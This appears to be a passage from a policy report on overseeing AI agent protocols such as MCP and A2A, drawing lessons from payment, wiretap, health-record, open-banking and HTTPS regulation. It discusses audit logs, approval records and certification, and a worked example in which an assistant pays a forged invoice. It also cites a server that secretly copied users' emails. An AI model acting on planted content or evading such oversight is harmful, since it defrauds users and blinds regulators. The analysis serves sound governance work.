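A standard container is easy to certify because its strength does not depend on what it carries, and its movements are easy to record because carriers already track them. But someone has to scan or open it to see what is inside. For containers entering American ports, the first two fractions in the coverage formula are close to one, while the third, the share of records that contain the information the regulator needs, is low or unknown.

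For agents, the equivalent of a container's safety plate would be a certificate that an MCP server handles messages correctly. If the parcel carrier's server had one, it would show that the server can process a booking, but not that the lamp shop's employee asked for one. Likewise, a log could record that an agent used the booking tool a thousand times without showing whether any of the bookings were fraudulent.

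Tool calls differ from containers in that they cost much less to inspect. Inspecting a container can mean unloading it and delaying a ship, whereas a program can simply read a tool call. If a language model needs 1,000 tokens to check a call and costs $1 per million tokens, each check costs a tenth of a cent. Scanning a container abroad would cost at least 100,000 times as much as one such check, based on Congressional Budget Office figures. MCP already requires a message's headers and body to agree, which automates part of the check that customs officers make on a manifest.

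Checks that are easy to run can still create a lot of work for people. Suppose ten calls in a million are harmful, and a checking program catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. At five minutes per flagged call, someone would need over 800 hours to find the nine harmful calls among about 10,000 false alarms. Port staff have the same problem on a smaller scale when ceramic tiles, which are naturally radioactive, set off a detector and a second test adds five to ten minutes.

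An inspector also learns less from reading an agent's call than from opening a container. Cocaine is contraband whoever packed it, but an instruction to delete a customer's records may be routine or disastrous depending on who gave it and why. Much of that context stays with the host, so how much a regulator can learn from the messages themselves depends on the details of the protocol.

Tool calls also leave less time for inspection than shipping does. CBP can demand data a day before loading because a voyage takes days or weeks, but a tool call may finish in under a second. A regulator could copy CBP's automatic holds by requiring large payments to wait for approval, but having a person review every call would remove most of the speed that makes agents useful.

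The regulator would also need access to the messages. The scanning trials failed largely because the containers were in other countries' ports, so it may be more practical to check calls where they arrive than where they start. A bank, for example, must follow the law of the country it serves, and it can refuse a payment whether the request comes through MCP or its website.

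## Rules attached to payment, telephone, health and web standards

The card industry's security rules depend on banks' power to refuse payments. Governments and companies have attached rules to other interfaces, including telephone switches, health-record software, bank accounts and web pages. Web encryption is now almost universal. Ten years after the American wiretapping law, however, most landline switches were still unchanged, and the law created records that Chinese hackers later copied.

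### Card payments

Any business that stores, processes or transmits card data has to follow the PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the council that maintains it. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) explains that a merchant has to report its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments in order to keep its account. The bank has to satisfy the card brands to keep its own membership. A merchant could therefore lose the ability to take cards even if no court or regulator gets involved.

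Businesses with more than six million card transactions a year need an on-site audit. Most smaller businesses fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a remote scan of their website. The scan cannot check how a business stores card numbers, so the bank relies on the business's own answers about storage.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scans by building a fake online shop with 35 security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to be certified. They ordered scans from six services, four of them approved by the council. After each scan, they fixed only what the service insisted on, then applied again.

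All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, such as sending sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and passed the shop with seven remaining. The worst, which the council had not approved, found seven and passed the shop with 25 remaining. Price was a poor indicator of quality, since a service costing $2,995 a year and another costing $495 used the same scanning system. Merchants choose and pay their scanning service, so a strict service risks losing customers to a lenient one.

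The researchers then checked 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. To avoid disturbing working websites, their tool looked for only 17 kinds of flaw, so it may have missed others.

Businesses also let their security lapse between annual assessments. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* covers interim checks, made some months before the final assessment. The share of organisations with every required control in place fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2023, although nearly all the organisations checked had passed an earlier assessment. Verizon, which sells these assessments, attributes part of the latest fall to the work of moving to a new version of the standard.

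Verizon's other measure improved slightly. On average, organisations lacked 5.8% of the required controls in 2016 and 4.5% in 2023, even though far fewer met all of them in 2023. Logging was among the weaker areas, with only 60.3% of organisations fully meeting the requirement to record and monitor access to card data.

A certified company can still be breached, as the retailer Target was. Target told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an assessor, Trustwave, had certified it on 20 September 2013. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), thieves broke into its network that November and December and took information on as many as 110 million customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts the cost Target reported at $248 million.

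Defenders of the standard reply that breached companies were not really following it. PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security* reports that Verizon found no breached organisation fully compliant at the time of its breach. This is some evidence that compliance protects companies, but investigators look harder after a theft than assessors do before one. Verizon's figures for 2023 also suggest that investigators would find something missing at about six companies in seven, whether or not they had been breached.

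One clear result of the card industry's PCI DSS rules, noted by Bucknall and colleagues, is that websites encrypted payments long before most of the web used encryption. The rules also encourage small shops to hand card data straight to a payment company such as Stripe, which reduces the shops' obligations but leaves more of the data with a few large firms.

### Telephone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required American telephone companies to build networks that officers with legal authority could tap. Police had once tapped calls by attaching clips to a wire at the local exchange, but this did not work with new digital switches. Carriers must be able to intercept one subscriber's calls, identify the numbers involved and deliver both to the government, while protecting other people's privacy.

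The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, explains in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) that the law does not let police dictate the design of a network, and that a carrier complies if it follows a suitable industry standard. The FBI joined the industry's standards groups but had little influence because companies dominated the voting, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008).

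No gatekeeper could keep a carrier that ignored CALEA off the telephone network, so the government had to go to court. The court could fine the carrier up to $10,000 a day under the U.S. Code (2022), but the *Enforcement orders* section allows a court to act only if police cannot reasonably use another technology or carrier instead.

*The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) gives several reasons why the FBI had not filed any enforcement actions under the law by 2006. The FCC had granted hundreds of extensions, and older equipment counted as compliant until the government paid to upgrade it. Local police needed wiretaps immediately, but one official said a hearing would take three months. That year the FCC decided it could enforce the law itself, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2006).

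Congress had set aside about $500 million for upgrades, and the FBI spent almost $452 million of it on software licences, which did not cover the cost of activating the software. After ten years, the FBI estimated that carriers had activated it on only 10% to 20% of landline switches, compared with about half of older mobile switches and 90% of mobile switches installed since 1995. Nobody knew the true figures, because carriers did not have to report them.

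When the new features worked, they helped police. Carriers could set up a tap remotely, so neither they nor the police had to visit the switch. But such a tap cost police about $2,200, compared with $250 for a traditional one, and some agencies could not afford as many as they wanted. Landlines also mattered less by 2004, when 88% of court-authorised wiretaps were for portable devices. The FCC extended the law to broadband and many internet calls only in 2005.

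Built-in interception also gives intruders a tool they would otherwise have to make. In Greece, unknown attackers used such a system to eavesdrop on about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) explains that they planted software on a switch whose interception interface followed a European standard modelled on CALEA. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) reports that the software was in four of Vodafone's switches. The software was discovered in January 2005, after one of the switches produced error messages about undelivered texts.

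Landau, a security researcher, has long criticised CALEA. She writes that an American standard for compliant switches did not require anyone to prove their identity before using the interception functions. A former National Security Agency official told her the agency had found security problems in every such switch it tested.

In 2024 investigators disclosed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. The FBI (2025) confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Landau thinks the breach "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA, though she had no technical details when she wrote. The FCC instead attributes it to publicly known weaknesses that the companies could have fixed. Both could be right if the hackers entered through a common flaw and then found wiretap records inside, in which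 case CALEA made the break-in more valuable but did not let them in.

The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against such intrusions. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November as unlawful and ineffective, and relied on carriers' voluntary commitments instead. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) said the attack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix their weaknesses.

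Intruders also target the government's own copies of such records. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that intruders got into the network the FBI uses to manage wiretaps. A law requiring companies to collect agents' tool calls in one place would create a similar target, because the records would contain business secrets and possibly passwords.

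### Health records

The United States used money to bring health-record software under its rules. Under the 2009 HITECH Act, the government paid doctors and hospitals for using electronic records, but only if the software was certified. From 2015 it also reduced Medicare payments to those that did not take part. Developers could still sell uncertified software, but few American hospitals had reason to buy it.

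Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared the adoption of electronic records in hospitals that could receive the payments and hospitals that could not, such as psychiatric hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, the share using electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly increase rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The scheme therefore seems to have added about eight points a year, at a total cost of more than $35 billion.

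Laboratories tested whether the software could perform set tasks, such as sending a prescription electronically. A developer could pass by preparing only for the test. The Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks, a large supplier, had typed the 16 drug codes used in the test directly into its program instead of enabling it to look up any drug. The company paid $155 million in 2017 to settle this and other claims. A technician who had worked for New York City exposed the problems, which the certifier had missed.

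Software that passed certification honestly could still be hard to use. In a survey by Edward Melnick and colleagues, American doctors gave their record systems an average of 45.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, on which typical software scores about 68. Certification had created strong demand for products with the required features, but doctors often did not choose the products they had to use.

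Certified systems were also bad at exchanging records, since the early rules rewarded hospitals more for having software than for sharing data. A later standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), lets one program request a specific item, such as a patient's allergies, from another. A 2020 rule required developers of certified software to give their customers a FHIR interface by the end of 2022. Developers that obstruct the exchange of records can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

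A few developers supply most hospitals, so the government could spread FHIR by regulating those developers. At the end of 2024 Epic, the largest, supplied about 42% of American acute-care hospitals, according to the research firm KLAS. Certification probably contributed to this concentration, because a small developer spreads the cost of testing over fewer customers. But hospitals also have reasons to prefer the system their neighbours use.

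### UK open banking

British banks were reluctant to share customers' data with competitors. Budgeting apps that needed the data often asked customers for their banking passwords and logged in as them. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to offer a common interface, so that customers could let another company read their account or make a payment from it without handing over a password.

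The Financial Conduct Authority decides which companies may use the interface. Authorised companies join a directory that issues digital certificates, and a bank's computer checks the certificate before answering a request. A company that loses its authorisation can no longer connect this way. The bank also asks the customer to approve the access, so it has a record of which access each customer approved.

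This arrangement removes a conflict of interest, because banks operate the interface but cannot refuse an authorised competitor without good reason, such as evidence of fraud. The competition authority enforced the order against the banks, five of which missed the January 2018 launch. Open banking had about a million users in January 2020 and 15 million in July 2025, although people with accounts at several banks may be counted more than once.

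The nine banks had to pay for the body that wrote the standards and ran the directory. An independent review criticised that body's management in 2021, and its head resigned. Security rules at first required users to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected. App makers complained that this drove customers away, and the regulator dropped the requirement in 2022.

A certificate shows that a company is authorised but does not show that a particular request is honest. The regulator has to find misconduct through ordinary supervision, though it can use the directory to identify which company to investigate.

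### Web encryption

The internet's designers left out security because its first users trusted one another. TCP/IP had no way to verify a message's stated source, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the network and disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected.

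The web's basic protocol, HTTP, also lacked encryption, so anyone between a reader and a website could read or alter its pages. HTTPS fixes this by sending HTTP through an encrypted connection. The website presents a certificate, issued by an organisation that browsers trust, to prove that it controls its address. HTTPS became a standard in 2000, but Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default in 2017.

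The technology worked, but certificates cost money and even experts found them difficult to install. A website's owner had to do the work, while most of the benefit went to visitors who could not easily see what they were missing. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with ending the delay:

- Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, gave websites free certificates and automated much of the work.
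- Browsers began warning people about unencrypted pages. Google's Chrome marked pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure" from January 2017, and all unencrypted pages from July 2018.
- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

By Google's count, the share of pages that Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the type of device, to 95–99% by 2020. The three changes came too close together for anyone to measure their separate effects. The federal mandate probably contributed least directly, since it covered a tiny part of the web, but it set a firm deadline for government websites. Free certificates may have made the browser warnings possible. Before free certificates existed, warnings on half the web would have annoyed users and penalized site owners who could not afford a certificate.

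In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created false certificates, one of which was used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Since 2018 Chrome has also required issuers to enter new certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can look for false ones.

HTTPS guarantees very little about the website itself. A fraudster can get a free certificate for a fake bank's address, and the connection will be properly encrypted. Encryption also prevents anyone between the user and the website from reading the traffic, so this successful rule made oversight from within the network harder.

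Other fixes to the internet have spread more slowly. IPv6, a 1998 replacement for the internet's addressing system, serves only about half of users, because it does not work directly with the old system and early adopters bore large costs. DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that the address it has looked up for a website is genuine, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which helps networks reject false claims about where to send traffic, reached 50% coverage only recently. In all three cases, early adopters paid for a benefit that depended largely on others joining them.

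### When control at an interface worked

The table compares the five main cases. Their results measure different things, so they show how each rule fared but not which saved the most money or prevented the most harm.

| Interface | Who could refuse access | What they checked | Result | Main cost or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Banks and card brands | Questionnaires, scans and some audits | 14.3% of organisations fully compliant at interim checks in 2023 | Certificates for insecure shops |
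| Telephone interception | Nobody; courts could impose fines | Very little, with no duty to report compliance | Active on 10–20% of landline switches by 2006 | A target for spies |
| US health records | Government, by withholding payments | Software in a laboratory | About eight extra percentage points of hospital adoption a year | Over $35 billion; poor usability |
| UK open banking | Banks, following the regulator's decisions | Each company's certificate | 15 million users in July 2025 | Costs for banks; repeated logins |
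| Web encryption | Browser makers | Encryption and certificate on each connection | 95–99% of pages in Chrome by 2020 | Easy certificates for fraudsters |

Having few gatekeepers made control easier when they did the checking themselves. A few browser makers could change what almost every website had to do, much as SWIFT could cut off a bank. The card industry also has only five main brands, but they left the checking to others. By April 2019 the council had approved 97 scanning companies, which competed for merchants' business. DNSSEC is a stronger counterexample, because central control has not produced adoption. A single organisation coordinates the top of the internet's naming system, yet hardly any software refuses an address for lacking a signature.

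Gatekeepers also need the right incentives. CALEA relied on carriers to build a capability that earned them nothing, and British banks would have gained from keeping competitors out. Britain let the banks operate the check but had a regulator decide whom to admit.

There has to be some penalty for refusing to adopt a standard, but its size mattered less than how reliably it was applied. A browser warning is mild, but every visitor sees it. CALEA's fine of $10,000 a day was severe, but as of 2006 the FBI had never sought it. Losing card payments could close a shop, but its bank would also lose a customer, so banks are probably reluctant to go that far. IPv6 and RPKI are exceptions, since each reached about half of its potential users with little threat of refusal, although IPv6 took 28 years to get there.

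Penalties can also encourage the wrong behaviour. American hospitals stood to lose money if they did not use certified software, so they bought it, and some developers built products to pass the certification test. A stricter penalty would have increased the demand for certificates without improving the software.

Control worked best when the gatekeeper could check the relevant property at the interface. A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted, but a PCI scanner cannot detect whether a shop stores card numbers safely. Being able to check was not enough to make control work, though. PCI scanners missed or excused many flaws that were visible from outside, and DNSSEC fell short even though any computer can verify its signatures. Open banking works without such a check. A certificate cannot show whether a company misuses data, but it identifies the company so that a regulator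 can punish it by other means.

CALEA provides the best evidence for including a requirement early. Carriers had activated the software on about 90% of newer mobile switches but only half of older ones, though part of this gap arose because the law excused older equipment until the government paid for upgrades. HTTPS became a requirement late and still succeeded, but only after about 15 years of slow progress and a change in browser defaults. FHIR was also late, and it spread once developers had to supply it to all their customers. Early inclusion is also risky, because a badly designed requirement spreads just as widely. The interception functions that Landau criticises, for example, were part of new switches from the start.

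Bucknall and colleagues suggest copying the changes that helped HTTPS spread. Someone could offer free, automated scanning and certification of MCP servers, and the official development kits could warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies and government agencies could require certification for their most important servers.

The makers of the most popular AI assistants could act as browser makers did, since there are few of them and they can refuse a connection automatically. It is less certain that they would want to, because an assistant that rejects many tools is less useful than a competitor that accepts them. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that the protocol still lacks technical definitions for many critical security features for agents, so assistants cannot yet check whether a server has those features and warn users if it doesn't.

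## What agent protocols can record and certify

A browser can refuse an unencrypted page because it can detect whether each connection is encrypted. Checking agents the same way would depend on what MCP and A2A require in each message. Both specifications cover identity, permissions and logging, but most of the provisions an investigator would rely on are only recommendations.

### Requirements and recommendations

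| Subject | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the software | Clients and servers SHOULD give a name and version with each message | An agent card describes the agent, and its publisher can sign it |
| Authorisation | Optional, with detailed rules for remote servers that use it | The card lists the permissions each skill needs |
| Human approval | A person SHOULD be able to refuse any call | An agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation |
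| Logging | Clients SHOULD log tool use for audit | Both sides SHOULD take part in tracing |

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) states that hosts must get a user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and under the document's rules the word is binding only in capitals. The overview adds that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server that receives a call cannot tell whether a person approved it or the host's developer disabled the consent prompt.

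The rules on authorisation are stricter, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page makes them optional. They build on OAuth, a common system in which a login service asks the user for permission and then issues an access token. The client attaches this token to every request as proof. The page tells local servers to take credentials from the user's machine instead. A server that uses tokens must reject any issued for a different server and must not pass on the ones it receives. Without these rules, the carrier's server could use the lamp shop employee's token elsewhere, and the records there would show that she had authorised something she never requested.

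A token also has scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need. If a call needs more, the server SHOULD list the missing scopes in its reply so that the client can ask the user again. But a scope usually covers a type of action, so a token that permits payments shows that the employee let her assistant pay people, not that she approved a particular payment.

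The US National Security Agency reviewed MCP in May 2026, before the latest revision. Its report, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), found that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, because the specification leaves audit requirements to developers. It recommends logging every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the result.

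A2A has a better built-in record in one respect. Its specification gives each task a unique identifier and a status, and lets the client retrieve the task's message history or list its tasks since a given date. But the agent doing the work may return a shortened history and does not have to reveal its plans or tools. An A2A guide from 2025 recommends that both sides keep detailed logs, with identifiers that let an engineer follow a request from one agent to the next.

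Version 1.0 of A2A added a status for tasks awaiting authorisation, so the task record can show that an agent stopped to ask for permission. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, says in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that the protocol does not define what that permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Some engineers want A2A to go further. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, they argue that companies need to trace agents' entire interaction history to satisfy auditors.

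### What the July 2026 revision changed for auditing

When MCP still had sessions, a request from the middle of a log was hard to interpret without the messages that had opened the session. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and should include the client's name (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so an investigator can interpret a single request on its own.

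Removing sessions also removed the ID that showed which calls came over the same connection. Investigators can sometimes group calls by a server-issued reference instead. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can issue a reference like "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model includes in later calls as an ordinary argument. The reference therefore appears in any log that keeps the arguments.

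The revision also standardized the names of the fields for trace context, a set of identifiers that each program passes to the next. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a trace that starts in the host can follow a call through the client and the server to whatever the server calls, and appear as one connected record. This is probably the revision's most useful change for auditors, but hosts don't have to start a trace.

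Records of approvals improved too. A server may now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request, so each question can be traced to something the user or the agent started. Earlier versions only recommended this. The client sends the user's answer and the call in one message, so a proxy can record them together. That message must have a different number from the original request, so an investigator has to link the two through the trace or other data they share.

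The revision deprecated a feature called Logging, which let a server send diagnostic messages to a client. This weakens oversight only slightly, because the feature did not require anyone to keep an audit record. The project tells developers to switch to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, or to plain error output. Logging will keep working for at least a year.

One change did make auditing harder. Clients can no longer ask a server for a list of its long-running tasks. The project removed this feature because, without sessions, it saw no safe way to limit the list to the client's own tasks. A2A still has such a list and requires the agent to show each authenticated client only the tasks that client may see.

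Most servers in the registry sample described earlier showed no sign of having adopted any of this by late November.

### Six criteria and five protocols

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols in June 2026. Besides MCP and A2A, it covered IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. Each protocol scored two points for a feature its specification fully defined, one for a feature it partly defined and none for a feature it lacked.

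| Criterion | What the protocol has to define | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Admission, removal and roles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberation | Structured argument and challenge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting | Combining preferences, with a quorum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dissent | Keeping minority positions in the result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
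| Audit and replay | A tamper-evident log for reconstructing decisions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP one point for audit because its sessions kept track of a connection and its tool calls return structured results. They withheld the second point because MCP has no tamper-evident log and does not guarantee that anyone can replay events. They assessed the November 2025 version, and MCP has since removed sessions, which were one of their two reasons for the first point. The new trace fields probably make up for that loss, but they do not make a log tamper-evident.

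Some of the scores are debatable. A2A received no credit for audit, although an official extension adds identifiers for tracing requests, which seem at least as useful as MCP's structured results. ACP is listed as a separate protocol even though it had merged into A2A ten months earlier.

A larger objection is that half the criteria (deliberation, voting and dissent) concern collective decisions. Kang and Diponegoro ask how a group of agents should decide something together, such as whether a proposed system meets compliance rules. A regulator investigating a payment does not need agents to vote or to preserve one another's dissent. Without these three criteria, MCP, A2A and ACP each get one point out of six, ERC-8004 gets two and ANP still gets none. The protocols therefore do poorly even without the criteria that are irrelevant to most regulators.

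Kang and Diponegoro gave zeros for human escalation, but a regulator might be more lenient. They did not count MCP's messages for asking users questions, because the protocol does not define when a decision is risky enough to need a person. For payments, a law could define this, for example by requiring approval above a certain amount, and the existing messages could carry the question and the answer.

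The comparison also covers only what each specification defines. A bank can build its own tamper-evident log around MCP by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash in the next. If every company designs its own log, investigators have to learn each company's format. Kang and Diponegoro think A2A's extension system could accommodate all six criteria, but they found no proposal to use it that way.

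### One payment and five places to record it

Suppose the lamp shop's employee tells her assistant to pay the carrier's November invoice for £1,840. The invoice is in her email, but someone has forged it and replaced the carrier's account number with another. The assistant reads the invoice, and its client sends this call to a payment server:

```
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
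Mcp-Name: pay_invoice
Mcp-Param-Amount: 184000

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "pay_invoice",
   "arguments": {"payee": "Northern Parcels",
                 "account": "20481137",
                 "amount_pence": 184000,
                 "reference": "INV-3071"},
   "_meta": {
     "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
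       {"name": "shop-assistant", "version": "2.3"}}}}
```

The message shows the payee, the account and the amount, but not the employee's instruction or the invoice. The fourth line uses an option from the July revision that lets a server's author choose which arguments are copied into headers. The shop's enforcement proxy can read the amount there and hold any payment above £1,000 for a manager. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page advises against copying passwords or personal data this way, because every program along the route can read the headers.

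| Recording point | Who runs it | What it can record | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host application | The assistant's maker or the employer | The instruction, the invoice, the model's output and any approval | Whether the invoice is genuine; what happens to the money |
| Enforcement proxy | The employer or its supplier | The tool, the arguments and the rule that allowed the call | The instruction; anything the agent does by another route |
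| MCP server | A payment or software company | The call, the token and its own request to the bank | What the agent read; which payee the employee meant |
| Registry | The MCP project or a private company | The server's publisher, address and listed version | Anything about individual payments |
| Bank | The shop's bank | Both accounts, the amount, the transfer and later complaints | The instruction; often, whether an agent or a person chose the payee |

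The host has the most informative record. If it keeps everything, an investigator can see that the employee asked to pay the carrier and that the account number came from the invoice. But logging is only recommended, and if the company that runs the host is at fault, it has a reason to get rid of the record.

The proxy can record which rule allowed or blocked each call, as Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability* proposes for companies that run agents on the Kubernetes system. An investigator could then see, for instance, that the call fell under the shop's rule for payments above £1,000, but not what the employee had asked for. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP's security, describes the same gap between firewalls, which cannot inspect the intent behind a message, and safety filters on the model, which cannot see what a tool call leads to.

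The payment server can match the token to an account, but if the whole shop shares one login, the token identifies only the shop and not the employee. The server may also have the only record of how it translated the call into the bank's format, which matters if the mistake happened in the translation.

The registry has no part in the payment. A regulator could use it to find out who published the server but not who used it, just as Stein's survey of public tools showed which payment tools existed but not who used them. The registry's operator could also remove a dangerous server from the list. But the official MCP registry relies on its community to report bad entries, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it has put off scanning servers' code until later versions.

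The bank records the payment whichever route the agent took, and it can refuse the payment or try to recover the money. The bank is also likely to hear about the fraud, once the carrier complains that it hasn't been paid and the shop contacts the bank.

None of the five can detect the forged invoice from this message alone. A proxy or bank with records of earlier payments could detect that the shop had always paid this carrier at a different account and prompt the employee to confirm the new one. This simple check would probably prevent more fraud than a complete log of the agent's messages.

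To reconstruct the payment afterwards, an investigator mainly needs the host's record of the instruction and the bank's record of the transfer. The protocol can help connect them through the trace identifier, which links the host, the proxy and the server. The link extends to the bank's record only if the server passes the identifier on and the bank stores it. Otherwise, the investigator has to match the records by amount, time and invoice number. Matching them is easy for one lamp shop but much harder for a company whose agents make thousands of similar payments a day.

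### Agent identifiers and disclosure

The client in this example calls itself "shop-assistant", and the payment server has no other evidence of its identity. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose a more reliable approach based on "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape how agents interact with the world. One of its purposes is attribution, or linking an action to a particular agent and to the person or company responsible for it.

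For attribution, Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which would tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, perhaps through existing login systems. Certification would let someone vouch for a claim about the agent, such as that it always asks before making a payment. An agent identifier would make this information available to anyone who deals with the agent. With such an identifier, the bank could look up the assistant's maker, the shop legally responsible for it and any certificates. It could then refuse agents that lack one, as browsers came to warn users about pages without HTTPS. Chan and colleagues also want ways to detect and undo harmful actions, including incident reports and rollbacks.

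According to AGNTCY, a client can already use the signature on a signed A2A card to confirm that the card came from its stated internet domain. The signature does not show that the card's contents are true, so a company could sign a card that describes a careless agent as careful. However, the signature would make it harder for the company to deny having made that claim.

Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, who lead the AI Disclosures Project, argue that protocols can be used for disclosure, with systems exchanging information about themselves as they work together. A company would then disclose its agents' behavior through the messages they routinely send, as well as in occasional reports. MCP already does this on a small scale, since a server has to describe its tools before any agent can use them. A future version could add fields for the model in use, the company responsible, or whether a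 person approved the call.

Information that the software needs to work is likely to be accurate, because errors cause failures that developers notice. If a tool's description omits a required argument, for example, calls to the tool will fail. But if a host always fills in "yes" in a field for human approval without asking anyone, the payment still goes through, so that field is reliable only if someone audits the hosts.

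The Model Context Protocol project has automated conformance tests, which it uses to score the official development kits. Since July, a proposed change to the standard cannot become final until the tests cover it. These tests could become the basis of a certificate, but they show only that software follows the specification. A host that keeps no audit log could still pass, because the specification recommends audit logs but does not require them.

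Certifying what a server does with its users' data is harder still because software, unlike a steel box, can change with each update. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that earned users' trust over 15 versions and then began secretly copying their emails to an outsider. An accurate certificate for any of those 15 versions could have given users no protection against the next one. The NSA says that a server users have approved can often gain new abilities or access to more data without asking them again.

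A certificate for one exact version would help only if the host checked the version before each connection. Even then, the certificate would cover only the server, not the agent. In the payment example, the money would still go to the forger even if every program had a valid certificate.

### Flaws in servers, and who should fix them

The authorisation rules protect users only if developers implement them correctly, and many have not. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that tested only remote MCP servers with authorisation, whose developers had at least tried to protect their users. Of these servers, 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic client registration, the process by which a new client signs itself up with a server's login service.

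A survey by the security company Astrix found that only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). The figure is third-hand, since Hyrax took it from a Microsoft team that had cited the survey. It also does not show that the remaining servers were unsafe. Some may use another kind of login, and a server that only provides weather forecasts may not need one.

The MCP project has responded by changing how clients register. A client's identifier is now a web address where its maker publishes a description of it. This is easier for server developers to implement correctly, and it helps attribution because a web address has an owner, whereas any client can use any name. The specification moved towards this method in November 2025 and deprecated the old one in July 2026. The old method is still supported so that existing login services keep working.

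The July revision also created a new security risk. Hyrax warns that some servers checked a client's credentials only when the client opened a session. Their developers now have to check credentials on every request. If they remove the session without adding those checks, the server will accept requests without verifying who sent them.

Developers disagree about whether such problems belong to the protocol or to the applications that use it. In April 2026, OX Security reported a weakness in how the official development kits start servers on a user's computer. Every server based on the kits inherited it. One proposed remedy was for clients to start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that the weakness was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the user's configuration is trustworthy. It said the host's developer should provide the safeguards. The project later revised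 its security policy to clarify this position.

Anthropic's argument was convenient for the company, but it also had a practical basis. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the remedy would have broken every existing local server until its author published the necessary description. But correcting a few official kits takes far less coordination than persuading thousands of developers, many of whom are not security specialists, to add the same safeguard. The change also becomes more disruptive with each new server, so postponing it makes it less likely to happen.

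The July version of the MCP specification requires servers to validate the input to their tools, control access and limit how often clients can call the tools. It also sets detailed rules for tokens. Critics sometimes understate these requirements. An individual draft for the IETF, for example, states that MCP "does not include normative security requirements". That criticism is fairer for consent and audit logs, where binding requirements are largely missing.

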